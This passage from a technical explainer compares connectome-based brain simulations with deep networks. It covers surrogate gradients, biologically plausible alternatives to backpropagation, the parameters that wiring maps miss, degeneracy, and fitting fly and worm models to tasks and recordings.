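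| Model of the unit | Usually a voltage that leaks, spikes and resets | A weighted sum put through a simple function |
| Time | Milliseconds, with delays | None, or numbered steps of no particular length |
| Signs | One sign for all of a neuron's outputs | Any weight can be positive or negative, and can switch |
| Objective | None | Low error or high reward |
| Learning during use | Usually none | Usually none |

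Some of these differences are less strict than the table suggests. Pugliese and colleagues simulated firing rates instead of spikes, and engineers can train deep networks with spiking units. Deciding which connections in a simulation are excitatory and which are inhibitory is partly guesswork. Shiu and colleagues treated glutamate as inhibitory, while *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treated it as excitatory, although both used FlyWire.

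A clearer difference is the role of time. A language model processes words in order, but its output would be the same if every step took twice as long. In a simulated fly brain, doubling the membrane time constant changes which inputs arrive close enough together to make a neuron fire.

A connectome simulation and a deep network are more like each other than like an animal in how they learn during use. The weights in Shiu and colleagues' simulation never change, and those of most deep networks stop changing when training ends. Bohnstingl, Woźniak and colleagues (2020) point out in *Online Spatio-Temporal Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that living brains adapt continuously, whereas backpropagation through time has to compute its updates offline.

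### Why do spikes block the gradient?

The gradient for $w_1$ included the slope of the hidden unit's response. Now replace that unit with one that sends out 1 if its input reaches a threshold of 1.2, and otherwise 0. With the original weights its input is 1, so it stays silent and the output is 0, which is 3 too low. Raising $w_1$ very slightly makes no difference, because the unit is still silent. The slope is zero, and so is the gradient:

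$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1} = -3 \times 2 \times 0 \times 2 = 0$$

The gradient for $w_2$ is also zero, since no spike passed through it. Gradient descent cannot improve the network, even though its output is badly wrong. *Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons From Deep Learning* (2021) calls this the dead neuron problem. Exactly at the threshold, the output jumps from 0 to 1, so the slope is undefined there.

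The usual remedy is a surrogate gradient, which Neftci, Mostafa and Zenke set out in *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (2019). The forward pass keeps its all-or-nothing spikes, but the backward pass uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. One curve in *Spiking Decision Transformers* (2025) has the slope

$$\frac{1}{(1 + \alpha\,|u|)^2}$$

where $u$ is the distance from the threshold and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the slope falls off. With $\alpha = 10$, the silent unit is 0.2 below its threshold and gets a slope of about 0.11. The gradient for $w_1$ is then −1.33 instead of zero. At the same learning rate, two updates raise $w_1$ to about 0.78, and the unit fires. Only then does $w_2$ start to change, because a weight still needs a spike to pass through it.

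The choice of curve can determine whether a neuron learns. *Spiking Decision Transformers* also describes a piecewise-linear surrogate whose slope is zero more than 0.1 from the threshold. With that surrogate, the unit in the example would never start firing.

A surrogate is not the true gradient of the spiking network, so a step that should reduce the error may not do so. *Elucidating the theoretical underpinnings of surrogate gradient learning in spiking neural networks* (2024) discusses two more principled methods. One adjusts the timing of spikes, for which real gradients exist, but it works only on spikes that already occur. The other adds noise so that the probability of a spike varies smoothly, but networks with several layers of noisy neurons are hard to train.

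Spikes make training by gradient descent awkward but don't rule it out, because surrogate gradients work well in practice. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026) cites a spiking network that identified 85.65% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories. This accuracy is comparable to that of modest conventional networks of similar size.

Memory is a bigger obstacle for a whole brain. In steps of 0.1 ms, one simulated second of Shiu and colleagues' model takes 10,000 steps and produces about 1.3 billion voltages, all of which backpropagation through time would have to store. BrainTrace, a software system for training spiking networks, avoids storing them by updating the gradients at every step of the simulation. It keeps an eligibility trace, a running record of recent activity at the synapses, and combines it with the current error, so the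 memory needed doesn't grow with the length of the simulation. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the trace takes roughly 2,000 numbers per example, whereas a separate trace for every connection would take a million. Cho and colleagues report that BrainTrace's developers have used it to fit a spiking model with FlyWire's wiring to activity recorded across regions of the fly brain.

### Six ways to combine wiring and training

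Many models use a connectome for some of their values and training for the rest. One way to do this is reservoir computing, in which a recurrent network stays untrained and its activity feeds a trained output layer:

$$r_{t+1} = f(W r_t + W_{\text{in}}\, x_t), \qquad y_t = W_{\text{out}}\, r_t$$

The input $x_t$ sets off activity $r_t$ that circulates through the fixed weights $W$ for a while. At any moment each neuron reflects a different mixture of recent inputs, and training only has to find a useful combination of these mixtures. When $W_{\text{out}}$ is the only trained part, linear regression can fit it without propagating errors back through the recurrent connections.

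The weakness is that the output layer can use only the activity the reservoir happens to produce. In *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity*, von Hünerbein, Benitez and colleagues (2026) call this an inefficient way to learn complex sequences. They describe a model that also trains its recurrent connections and can learn long sequences with as few as 30 hidden neurons, while models that rely on slow neuronal dynamics for memory need thousands.

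Yu, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Biological Processing Units*, used the larval fly's connectome as a reservoir, but trained the weights leading into it as well as those leading out. Jin and colleagues kept the adult brain's wiring fixed and trained nearly everything around it to steer a simulated fly. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, trained a few hundred properties of neurons and synapses, each shared by all cells of the same type. Cho and colleagues trained every connection. For comparison, they built an ordinary network with about the same number of weights, in which 5,058 units all connect to each other.

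| Design | Example | Taken from the connectome | Set by training | Trained values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing trained | Shiu and colleagues | Wiring, signs, synapse counts | Nothing (one constant tuned by hand) | 0 |
| Trained output on a fixed reservoir | Yu and colleagues, who also train the input | Wiring, signs, synapse counts | Weights into and out of the reservoir | About 339,000 for recognising digits |
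| Trained input, output and unit rules around fixed wiring | Jin and colleagues | Wiring, signs, synapse counts | Input and output networks, a shared update rule, a description of each neuron | A list for each neuron, plus shared weights |
| A few hundred shared biophysical parameters | Lappalainen and colleagues | Wiring, relative synapse counts | Time constants, resting voltages, strength per synapse | 734, plus a separate output network |
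| Every edge trained | Cho and colleagues | Wiring only | The strength and sign of every edge | 25.6 million |
| Ordinary deep network | Comparison network of Cho and colleagues | Nothing | Every recurrent weight | About 25.6 million |

The number of trained values is a poor guide to how biological a model is. Lappalainen and colleagues trained only 734 values, but these control how every neuron in the circuit responds. Yu and colleagues kept about 65,000 connectome weights fixed, but to recognise handwritten digits they linked 784 pixels to 430 sensory neurons through about 337,000 trained weights, five times the number of fixed ones. With so many trained input weights, a good score is weak evidence about the connectome's wiring unless the same set-up does worse with different wiring.

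Cho and colleagues fixed the input and output and trained everything in between, which is almost the reverse of a reservoir. A neuron in their network can excite one partner and inhibit another, which the sign rule in Shiu and colleagues' model forbids.

This variety makes "a fly brain learned to do X" a nearly meaningless description. After the release of MaleCNS, people posted videos of simulated flies playing video games and controlling robots. Mineault looked at the source code he could find and saw that some projects trained a very flexible controller on top of the connectome, while others backpropagated through it. He argues that the connectome is irrelevant in such cases.

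### Could a brain use backpropagation?

Researchers who fit a connectome-constrained network by gradient descent aren't claiming that the fly got its parameter values that way. But an animal that learns faces the same problem that backpropagation solves, called credit assignment, which is to find the few synapses worth changing among a great many. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025) compares it to working out which moves decided a game of chess.

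The most famous objection to backpropagation in brains is already visible in the two-weight example, where the gradient for $w_1$ contained the value of $w_2$. For a whole layer, the errors $e$ depend on the errors $e^{\uparrow}$ in the layer above:

$$e = f' \odot \left(W^{\mathsf T} e^{\uparrow}\right)$$

Here $W^{\mathsf T}$ is the matrix of forward weights with its rows and columns swapped, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. A computer can look up $W$ at any time, but a chemical synapse carries signals in one direction, so a brain would have to send errors back through other neurons whose synapses had matching strengths. Biologists know of no mechanism that copies a strength from one synapse to another, which is called the weight transport problem.

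Timing is the other main difficulty. The backward pass cannot begin until the forward pass has finished, and by then a brain's neurons may be responding to something new. Backpropagation through time is even less plausible in a brain, because it needs a complete record of the activity and replays it in reverse. *From brains to AI*, from the European neuroscience infrastructure EBRAINS, states that a brain can do neither.

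### Learning from local signals

A local rule changes a synapse using only signals present at that synapse. The simplest is Hebb's rule, which strengthens a connection when the neurons on both sides are active together. In the two-weight network, it would add $0.05 \times 2 \times 1 = 0.1$ to $w_1$ whether the output was too low or too high. Hebb's rule can pick out patterns that recur in the input, but it does not use the target.

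Spike-timing-dependent plasticity is a more precise version that biologists have observed in living cells. A synapse gets stronger if the sending neuron fires up to about 20 ms before the receiving one, and weaker if the order is reversed. Al Mubasher and Awad report that a spiking network with this rule reached 95% accuracy on handwritten digits using 6,400 excitatory neurons. Nobody has made such a rule work at the scale of a modern deep network.

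A third factor, such as dopamine, can signal whether the result was good. These chemicals spread slowly and reach many cells at once, so they carry little information about which synapses contributed to the result. The e-prop algorithm, described in *Biologically inspired alternatives to backpropagation through time* (2019), uses an error signal specific to each neuron. Each synapse keeps an eligibility trace, the product of recent incoming spikes and the receiving neuron's surrogate slope, and the error signal turns this trace into a weight change. E-prop doesn't need to replay activity in reverse, but it ignores effects that travel through other neurons, and it still needs a way to deliver a suitable error signal to each cell. On speech sounds and two Atari games, it performed almost as well as backpropagation through time.

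Feedback alignment avoids weight transport by sending errors back through fixed random weights. In the example, replacing $w_2 = 2$ in the backward pass with a random 0.7 gives a gradient of −1.4 instead of −4, so the step is smaller but in the right direction. A random −0.7 would have pushed $w_1$ the wrong way, but in larger networks the forward weights tend to adapt during training until the random feedback becomes useful. Feedback alignment still performs poorly on hard problems, reaching only about a quarter of backpropagation's accuracy on ImageNet.

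Feedback weights that learn do much better. In *Deep Learning without Weight Transport*, Akrout, Wilson and colleagues (2019) tested two ways for a feedback path to acquire the right weights without copying them. The two methods had error rates of 23.4% and 23.9% on ImageNet, against 22.9% for backpropagation. One of them makes matching changes to the forward and backward synapses, and von Hünerbein and colleagues object that this only replaces the problem of copying weights with the problem of copying changes. EBRAINS's *Using noise to regulate information flow in neural networks* describes a newer rule that uses small random differences in spike timing to measure, at each synapse, the mismatch between the forward and backward weights. Weight transport no longer looks like a decisive objection, although brains may not use a method that works in a computer.

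### Predictive coding and the problem of timing

In predictive coding, separate error neurons carry the difference between a neuron's activity and what other neurons predict. Take the two-weight network again, and hold its output at the target of 3. The hidden unit's input predicts that $h$ should be 1, but with $h = 1$ the output prediction is only 2. The network settles where the two errors balance:

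$$\text{minimise } \tfrac{1}{2}(3 - 2h)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(h-1)^2 \;\Rightarrow\; h = 1.4$$

The remaining errors are 0.2 at the output and 0.4 at the hidden unit. Each weight changes in proportion to the activity entering it times the error at its far end, which is $1.4 \times 0.2 = 0.28$ for $w_2$ and $2 \times 0.4 = 0.8$ for $w_1$. The ratio of these changes is about 1 to 2.9, compared with 1 to 4 under backpropagation. Predictive coding still moves both weights in the right direction, and it uses only local quantities. Under certain limiting assumptions, the two methods agree exactly.

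Al Mubasher and Awad list predictive coding as free of the weight transport problem. This seems too generous, because the output error was still multiplied by $w_2 = 2$ on its way to $h$. The standard model assumes matching weights in both directions, and von Hünerbein and colleagues consider the problem unsolved in that model unless a mechanism is added.

The network also needs time to settle, and the input must hold still meanwhile. A possible answer is for neurons to respond to where their voltage is heading. Shiu and colleagues' voltage equation can be rearranged as

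$$v + T\frac{dv}{dt} = V_{\text{rest}} + g$$

The right-hand side is the current input, so a neuron whose output depends on its voltage plus $T$ times the rate of change would follow its input without the 20 ms lag. Complete cancellation also erases memory of past input, so a later version of the theory, published in *Nature Communications* in 2026, lets neurons anticipate future input or retain past input over different lengths of time. This approximates backpropagation through time without replay. Most of this is still theory, and EBRAINS reports that the team is now searching for signs of it in brain recordings.

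### What do recordings from brains show?

These theories need error signals that differ from neuron to neuron, and until recently neuroscientists doubted that brains could produce such precise signals. Testing this is hard because researchers don't normally know how a single neuron contributes to a behaviour, according to MIT. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, avoided this problem by defining the contribution themselves. Mice earned rewards by changing the activity of two intermingled groups of four or five neurons, and the experimenters chose how each group's activity counted towards the reward.

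Francioni and colleagues found signals in the neurons' dendrites whose sign depended on the role the team had assigned to each neuron. In the *Nature* version of their study, they also report that the signals predicted how activity would change during learning, and that disrupting them with light impaired learning. This is the best evidence so far that a brain sends individual neurons their own teaching signals. It doesn't show that errors pass back through a series of layers, as they do in deep learning.

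Other results count against that stronger idea. von Hünerbein and colleagues cite an ongoing study by the OpenScope initiative which suggests that error signals only partly reach higher areas of the cortex. This is a problem for versions of predictive coding that pass errors upwards at every level. It fits better with models in which predictions travel up and errors travel down, but nobody has yet confirmed that errors travel across several areas.

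If dendrites do carry teaching signals, a simulation with one voltage per neuron cannot represent them. Von Hünerbein and colleagues argue that powerful local learning requires separate compartments, which let a synapse compare a neuron's activity with the activity predicted from its inputs. They developed several of the models they review, so they are not neutral. *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* describes a model from another group, in which the error is the difference between top-down excitation and inhibition from neighbouring cells, both arriving at the same dendrite. All of this work concerns the mammalian brain, mostly the cortex, which insects lack.

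The comparison with backpropagation is also slightly unfair to the local rules. Al Mubasher and Awad point out that today's chips are very good at multiplying large, dense matrices, which backpropagation requires, but poor at sparse updates made at different times. Still, they found no alternative that avoids all of backpropagation's biologically doubtful assumptions and works at large scale.

### A connectome does not contain the learning rule

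A trained network's weight file doesn't record the error measure, learning rate or examples used to train it. Similarly, a connectome doesn't show how its wiring formed, and researchers have no training code to consult, as they might for an artificial network. Evolution, growth and experience all shaped the wiring, but the map captures only their combined result when the animal died.

The wiring of a living brain keeps changing. *Learning reorganizes dendritic and stabilizes axon initial segment inhibitory synapses* describes an experiment that followed inhibitory synapses in the mouse hippocampus, a region important for memory, over two weeks. After the mice learned to fear a sound, the synapses on dendrites reorganised, while those at the start of the axon became more stable. A map made before training would have differed from one made after, and neither would have shown what caused the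 change.

Synapses that look alike can also follow different learning rules. *Synaptic plasticity through a naturalistic lens* describes a rule in the hippocampus that needs no repetition and no joint firing. A single long electrical event in the dendrite strengthens inputs that were active within a few seconds before or after it. This time window is a hundred times longer than the 20 ms window of spike-timing-dependent plasticity, but an electron microscope image of the synapse doesn't show the difference.

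This limits simulations of flies less than simulations of mammals. Mineault notes that fly brains are very similar between individuals and that much of their function depends on wiring, while in mammalian cortex more depends on learning. The larval connectome came from an animal about six hours old, which had had little time to learn. A map like that may be enough to simulate an innate response to sugar, but to simulate a fly that learns to avoid an odour, a modeller has to add a learning rule that the map cannot supply.

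## What does the wiring leave out, and can the missing values be inferred?

Besides a learning rule, a connectome lacks other information that a modeller needs. Electron microscope images show where neurons touch, but not how strongly or quickly one affects another. Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron the same constants, while Pugliese and colleagues drew the constants at random. Modellers can also infer the missing values by training the model on a task the circuit performs or by fitting it to recordings of the circuit's activity. This works only if the wiring, together with the task or recordings, rules out most of the wrong values.

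### What do the images miss?

| Missing from the map | What it can change |
|---|---|
| Strength of each synapse | Whether a given number of synapses makes a partner fire or barely affects it |
| Receptors on the receiving cell | Whether a connection excites, inhibits or does nothing |
| Ion channels | How easily a neuron fires, and whether it fires single spikes, bursts or nothing |
| Time constants | Which inputs arrive close enough together to add up, and how fast a rhythm runs |
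| Most electrical synapses (the worm's map includes them) | Whether neighbouring cells become active together |
| Neuromodulators and neuropeptides | Which wired connections are in use, and which cells affect each other without a synapse |
| Plasticity | How connections change with experience |
| Internal state, such as hunger | How the animal responds to the same stimulus at different times |

The missing values can matter as much as the wiring. In Shiu and colleagues' model, 162 synapses have to deliver a spike at the same instant to make a resting neuron fire. If the membrane time constant is 10 ms instead of 20, the calculated number falls to 102, because the voltage responds faster and rises further before the input fades. Some connections that were too weak to make the neuron fire would then be strong enough, even though the wiring is the same.

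Even the sign of a connection, excitatory or inhibitory, can be unclear. The worm neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY through glutamate, but *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma et al., 2023) notes that AFD excites AIY overall because it also releases a neuropeptide. Other connections may have no effect. *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network* (Dvali, Seguin et al., 2024) points out that a synapse cannot work if the receiving cell lacks the right receptors, and that neuromodulators can temporarily activate some of an animal's connections and not others.

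Neuromodulators can also be essential to a behaviour. SoylentNews reposted an MIT account of how worms turn towards pleasant smells and away from unpleasant ones. The researchers found that removing the neuromodulator tyramine from a single type of neuron largely disrupted both the turning and the sequence of neural activity behind it.

Some signals bypass synapses, which is probably why Shiu and colleagues' simulation got Usnea wrong. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) maps this "wireless" signalling in the worm. The average worm neuron has more neuropeptide links than synaptic ones, according to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*.

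### Can different circuits behave the same?

The missing values are harder to infer because more than one set of them can often produce the same behaviour. Biologists call it degeneracy when very different parameters give the same output.

The standard example is the pyloric circuit of crabs and their relatives, a small group of neurons that drives a rhythm in the stomach. Prinz, Bucher and Marder showed in 2004 that computer models of this circuit could produce almost the same rhythm with widely different settings. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* describes two model circuits that fire in the same pattern although their ion channels and synapses have completely different properties. Marder (2018), in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, reports that many of the values that matter to the circuit vary two- to sixfold among real animals, and suggests that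 each animal has found its own "good enough" solution.

In Shiu and colleagues' equations, two neurons with different values can also behave almost identically. When a neuron's partners fire steadily, its average input is proportional to the strength of each synapse (0.275 mV as standard) times the input time constant $\tau$ (5 ms as standard). A neuron with synapses half as strong (0.1375 mV) and inputs that last twice as long (10 ms) would receive the same average input, so a researcher who recorded only steady activity could hardly tell the two apart. A sudden volley of spikes would distinguish them, because the standard neuron fires when 162 synapses are active at once, while the other needs 204.

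*Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability* shows that real pyloric circuits with the same normal rhythm break down in different ways at extreme temperatures. A model that reproduces an animal's normal activity may therefore wrongly predict what happens when a researcher silences a neuron or gives a drug.

Conversely, circuits with the same wiring can behave differently. *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) presents a method for moving a model circuit from one rhythm to another by adjusting the neurons' internal properties without changing any connections. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* bases its conclusion on a pyloric model with three cells, seven synapses and 27 ion-channel values. The greater sensitivity to intrinsic conductances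 is a problem for connectome models, because a connectome is at least a rough guide to synapses but not to ion channels.

Degeneracy is more severe in some circuits than in others. Pugliese and colleagues' walking rhythm persisted when they drew the neurons' constants at random, so the wiring does restrict that circuit's behaviour. One way to find out how much a circuit's behaviour leaves its parameters undetermined is to look for every set of values that reproduces it, not just one. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* does this for a pyloric model with 31 parameters, using a neural network to estimate the full range of values that fit the data.

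### Why did the worm's wiring fail to predict its activity?

Researchers have had the worm's wiring since 1986, so the worm is the obvious animal for testing whether a connectome predicts activity. The test became practical in 2021, when a colour-coded map of the worm's cell types let researchers identify individual neurons in whole-brain recordings. The Transmitter reports that neurons' joint activity did not correlate with the wiring, and an independent team found the same the following year. These studies could only compare neurons that happened to be active, and two neurons can be active together without either affecting the other.

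Randi and colleagues directly measured how neurons affect each other by activating one at a time with optogenetics and recording activity in all the others with a fluorescent protein. They stimulated a neuron every 30 seconds in 113 worms, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of the possible pairs in the head. Only 1,310 pairs, or 6%, passed their strict test for a reliable effect.

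The wiring partly predicted which neurons affected each other. Neurons with a direct connection were more likely to do so, and the likelihood fell as the number of steps between them grew. But a large fraction of directly connected pairs showed no effect. Since signals can also take indirect routes, Randi and colleagues simulated the whole network, taking the weights from the connectome and estimating the signs from gene expression. The $R^2$ between simulated and measured responses was below zero, which means the simulation did worse than predicting the average response for every pair. Fitting the weights and signs to the measurements, without allowing any new connections, improved the agreement, but it was still poor.

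Part of the explanation is signalling outside synapses. Worms with a defective *unc-31* gene have trouble releasing neuropeptides and some other transmitters that carry such signals. Activity in 18 of these mutants matched the wiring somewhat better, though still poorly. In 53 pairs of neurons, Randi and colleagues found a reliable effect in normal worms and none in the mutants, so these neurons may communicate only outside synapses. Their signals were about as fast as those of other connections.

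Dvali and colleagues found that the wiring and the measured signals also differ in their larger structure. They divided 188 head neurons into communities, groups with similar patterns of connection. The wiring gave 20 communities and the signals gave six, with little overlap in membership. The main exception was the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, whose neurons have only two synaptic connections to the rest of the nervous system. Neurons with many synaptic partners were mostly not the most influential, apart from the pair AVEL and AVER.

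The worms were immobilised during the recordings, and the added genes made them sluggish even when they could move, so their signalling may not be normal. The simulation also relied on assumptions about timescales, and errors in those assumptions would make the wiring look less informative than it is.

A later model from the same laboratory did much better. *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* describes a linear model in which one neuron can directly affect another only if the connectome has a synapse between them. The team fitted the connection strengths to the stimulation recordings and tested the model on worms not used for fitting. Its predictions matched the measured responses 92% as well as repeated measurements matched each other. The model also predicted responses between many pairs of neurons with no direct connection, because signals could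 pass through other neurons. Models with equally sparse but shuffled wiring did much worse, and adding connections that are not in the connectome did not improve the predictions.

The simplest way to reconcile these results is that the wiring shows which routes signals can take, but synapse counts predict signal strength poorly. The fitting method must also matter, since Randi and colleagues fitted the strengths too and had less success.

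The 92% score is relative to how much responses vary from one worm to another, so it doesn't measure how much of the worm's activity the model explains. If responses in different worms had a correlation of only 0.5, for example, a model with a correlation of 0.46 would score 92%. A fitted model might also imitate a wireless signal by sending it along an indirect wired path, because the pairs that affect each other are only 2.1 steps apart on average. Hannes Buelow, a neuroscientist who wasn't involved, told The Transmitter that the result is evidence of a causal link between wiring and activity but doesn't show where the link lies. Matthew Creamer, one of the model's developers, said that wireless signals may still be very important for individual connections.

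### Can a task supply the missing values?

Fitting a model to recordings requires many recordings. Lappalainen and colleagues tried to do without them by training a model to perform the circuit's function. They chose the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, which biologists had already studied in detail. Their model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and 1,513,231 connections, arranged in 721 columns that correspond to points in the fly's field of view.

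Many of these neurons signal without spikes, so the model gives neuron $i$ a voltage that changes smoothly:

$$\tau_{t_i}\frac{dV_i}{dt} = -V_i + V^{\text{rest}}_{t_i} + \sum_j \alpha_{t_i t_j}\,\sigma_{t_i t_j}\,N_{ij}\,\max(0, V_j) + e_i$$

Here $t_i$ is the neuron's cell type, $N_{ij}$ is the synapse count from neuron $j$, $\sigma$ is the connection's sign, and $e_i$ is the light reaching the neuron, which is zero except in photoreceptors. The connectome supplies the counts, and the signs come mostly from data on gene expression. Training fits the time constant $\tau$ and resting voltage $V^{\text{rest}}$ of each cell type, and the strength $\alpha$ of a single synapse for each pair of connected types. Ten synapses between the same two types are always twice as strong as five, but the strength of a single synapse can differ from one pair of types to another.

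This leaves 734 unknown values: 65 time constants, 65 resting voltages and 604 synapse strengths. (There are 65 instead of 64 because the model treats one very large cell type as two.) Lappalainen and colleagues calculated how many unknowns there would be with fewer assumptions:

| Assumption added at each step | Values to find |
|---|---|
| Any neuron may connect to any other | 2.2 billion |
| The same circuit repeats at every point in the visual field | 3.0 million |
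| Connections reach only nearby columns | 384,605 |
| Only the 604 pairs of types with known connections are connected | About 55,000 |
| Relative strengths follow synapse counts | 734 |

The largest single reduction in unknowns comes from the regular layout of the fly's visual system, which repeats the same circuit across the eye. The last two steps, which rely on the measured wiring, together reduce the unknowns by a factor of about 500. Most other parts of the brain are less regular, so the same method would leave many more unknowns there.

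The training task was to estimate optic flow, the direction and speed of motion in each part of an image. Lappalainen and colleagues used clips from *Sintel*, a computer-animated film for which the exact motion is known. Each clip lasted 19 frames, or about 0.8 seconds. A small decoding network turned the activity of 34 cell types into an estimate of the motion, and backpropagation through time adjusted the decoder and the 734 values together. The decoder received the activity at only one instant, so it could not detect motion by itself, and the model neurons had to compare the present image with earlier ones.

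The team trained 50 models with the same wiring on the same task because they expected to find more than one solution. They did not use recordings of neurons in training, so they could test the models against results from 26 earlier studies.

Most of the cell types in this circuit respond more strongly either to light getting brighter (ON) or to light getting darker (OFF). Experiments had established the preference of 32 types, and the median prediction of the 50 models was right for all 32. The model that performed best on the task was right for 30. Some neurons are also direction selective, meaning that they respond more to motion in one direction than in others. T4 neurons detect moving bright edges and T5 neurons detect moving dark edges, and each has four subtypes, one for each main direction. The models reproduced this, and they correctly showed no direction selectivity in the neurons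 that provide input to T4 and T5.

The models also suggest how a T4 neuron detects the direction of motion. The subtype T4c, which prefers upward motion, receives fast excitation from the centre of its field of view and slower inhibition from a point above. An edge moving up reaches the centre first, so the excitation takes effect before the inhibition arrives. An edge moving down reaches the upper point first, so the slow inhibition coincides with the excitation and cancels much of it. Experiments on flies support this explanation. The models also predict that T4 neurons with the same preferred direction strengthen each other's responses, a possibility researchers had largely overlooked.

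### How much did the wiring contribute?

Lappalainen and colleagues also tested models that had the right wiring but random values in place of the trained ones. These models still predicted ON and OFF preferences accurately, so the wiring and signs were enough for that, and the perfect score on those preferences is little evidence of what training contributed. The models predicted direction selectivity poorly, which suggests that it required training as well.

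The researchers then withheld parts of the connectome and let training fill them in. Predictions of ON and OFF remained accurate as long as the models had the correct signs. Data on which individual neurons connect were enough to predict how direction-selective a neuron is, but not which direction it prefers. Data showing only which cell types connect gave poor predictions. Merging the four subtypes of T4 did not worsen the predictions, but merging all excitatory types into one and all inhibitory types into another made them as poor as those of the random models. Cho and colleagues' network, which keeps only the wiring, therefore lacks information that these models needed to match real neurons.

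Lappalainen and colleagues argue that the method works partly because brains are sparsely connected. If most pairs of neurons have no connection, training has fewer strengths to find and fewer ways to solve the task with the wrong ones. They tested this on artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. For each level of sparsity, they built 25 networks to stand in for real brains. For each of these, they trained a second network on the same task, giving it the same connections but not their strengths, and compared the activity of matching neurons. The median correlation was 0.85 when 10% of possible connections were present and 0.38 when 80% were. When the second network also received a noisy estimate of each connection's strength, the correlation was above 0.9 at every level of sparsity.

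This supports their argument, but the conditions were favourable. The two networks in each pair used the same kind of artificial neuron, whereas a model only approximates the rules a real neuron follows. The signals also ran in one direction, without the loops common in brains. Even a small percentage of connections can be a large number, because an average neuron in MaleCNS has about 153 inputs.

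### Right answer, wrong mechanism

All 50 models have the same wiring and perform the task about equally well, but they don't all work the same way. Lappalainen and colleagues sorted them by how T4c neurons responded to film clips and found three groups. T4c preferred upward motion in the first group, as it does in flies, preferred downward motion in the second, and had no preference in the third. The groups' average task errors were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, in that order, so the group with the direction reversed had an average error less than 0.4% higher than the group that matched flies.

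The two direction-selective groups of models differed in Mi4 and Mi9, two cell types that inhibit T4. In real flies, Mi4 responds to light and Mi9 to dark. The models with the correct T4c direction had these preferences right, while those with the reversed direction had them swapped. A recording from T4c alone would therefore be enough to reject the wrong group, which would also correct the predictions for Mi4 and Mi9.

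Across all 50 models, those with lower task error tended to have more realistic direction selectivity in T4, T5 and their inputs (correlation 0.60). Lappalainen and colleagues suggest using task error to judge which models are most likely to be right. This looks optimistic given a later study by Karaneen and colleagues, cited in *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026). They retrained groups of these models and found that similar task performance did not reliably identify the ones whose neurons respond as they do in flies.

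Dhawan also tested the 50 published models directly. In one test, Dhawan silenced the output of T4 and T5, the neurons usually considered essential for detecting motion, and measured whether each model could still detect motion in eight clips. Forty models succeeded on at most two clips. The other ten succeeded on at least three, so they have some way of detecting motion that doesn't depend on T4 and T5.

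Another test used an illusion in which flies turn as if a stationary pattern were moving. The pattern's brightness changes gradually and then jumps back, and the flies' response depends on T4 and T5. Dhawan predicted in advance that at least 35 of the 50 models would show the illusion for both versions of the pattern, in which the gradient runs in opposite directions. Three models showed it for one version, three others showed it for the other, and none showed it for both.

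A possible reason is that the researchers trained the models to report motion accurately, and seeing motion in a stationary pattern is an error. Dhawan's experiments don't establish that this is the cause, but it illustrates a general weakness of training on a task. People choose the task, and evolution did not select flies for accuracy on clips from an animated film. A fly only needs to see motion well enough to survive, and its mistakes are part of how its brain works.

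Motion detection also suited this method unusually well. Biologists already knew roughly what the circuit does, so Lappalainen and colleagues could choose a suitable task. They also knew the responses of many of its neurons, so they could check the results. For most of the fly's brain, nobody can specify the task as precisely. The team built the model's map by combining partial reconstructions of the visual system and repeating the result across the whole eye. They guessed the transmitters of some cell types and left out electrical synapses and neuromodulators.

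### How many neurons would researchers have to record?

The T4c example suggests that a few recordings can reveal a lot about the missing values. *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025) develops a theory of when this works. It uses two simulated networks, a teacher that stands for a real brain and a student that has the same connectome. The student lacks the properties of the teacher's individual neurons, such as their gains (how strongly they respond to input) and biases (how active they are without it). Training adjusts the student until its activity matches that of a few recorded neurons in the teacher. The test is whether the student also predicts the activity of the teacher's unrecorded neurons.

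Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found that a connectome without recordings often leaves neural activity undetermined, because the same wiring behaves differently with different gains and biases. When they added recordings from a small number of neurons, a model network that had the connectome predicted the activity of the rest well above chance, while models without the connectome failed. They tested this on several artificial networks and on two networks based on fly connectomes, one of a larval circuit that controls movement and one of the adult's head-direction system, which works like a compass.

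The number of recordings needed depends on the dimensionality of the activity and not on the number of neurons. Dimensionality is roughly the number of independent patterns that combine to make up the activity of the whole network. A simplified example shows why it matters. Suppose every neuron in a circuit receives a mixture of just two signals, $x$ and $y$, and the connectome gives the proportions. Neuron A receives $3x + y$ and neuron B receives $x - y$. If their inputs at some moment are 5 and −1, then

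$$3x + y = 5, \quad x - y = -1 \;\Rightarrow\; x = 1,\; y = 2.$$

A third neuron that receives $2x + 4y$ must then have an input of 10. Two recordings are enough to work out the input to every other neuron, whether the circuit has ten neurons or ten thousand. If there were five independent signals, at least five recordings would be needed. Without the connectome, we wouldn't know the proportions for the third neuron, so recording A and B would not help predict its input.

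The choice of neurons also matters. If B received $6x + 2y$, its input would always be twice A's, so recording it would add no information. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory estimates which neurons would improve the predictions most, so experimenters could record those first. The real problem is harder than the example because the recorded neurons' gains and biases are also unknown, so solving a few equations isn't enough and the student has to be trained.

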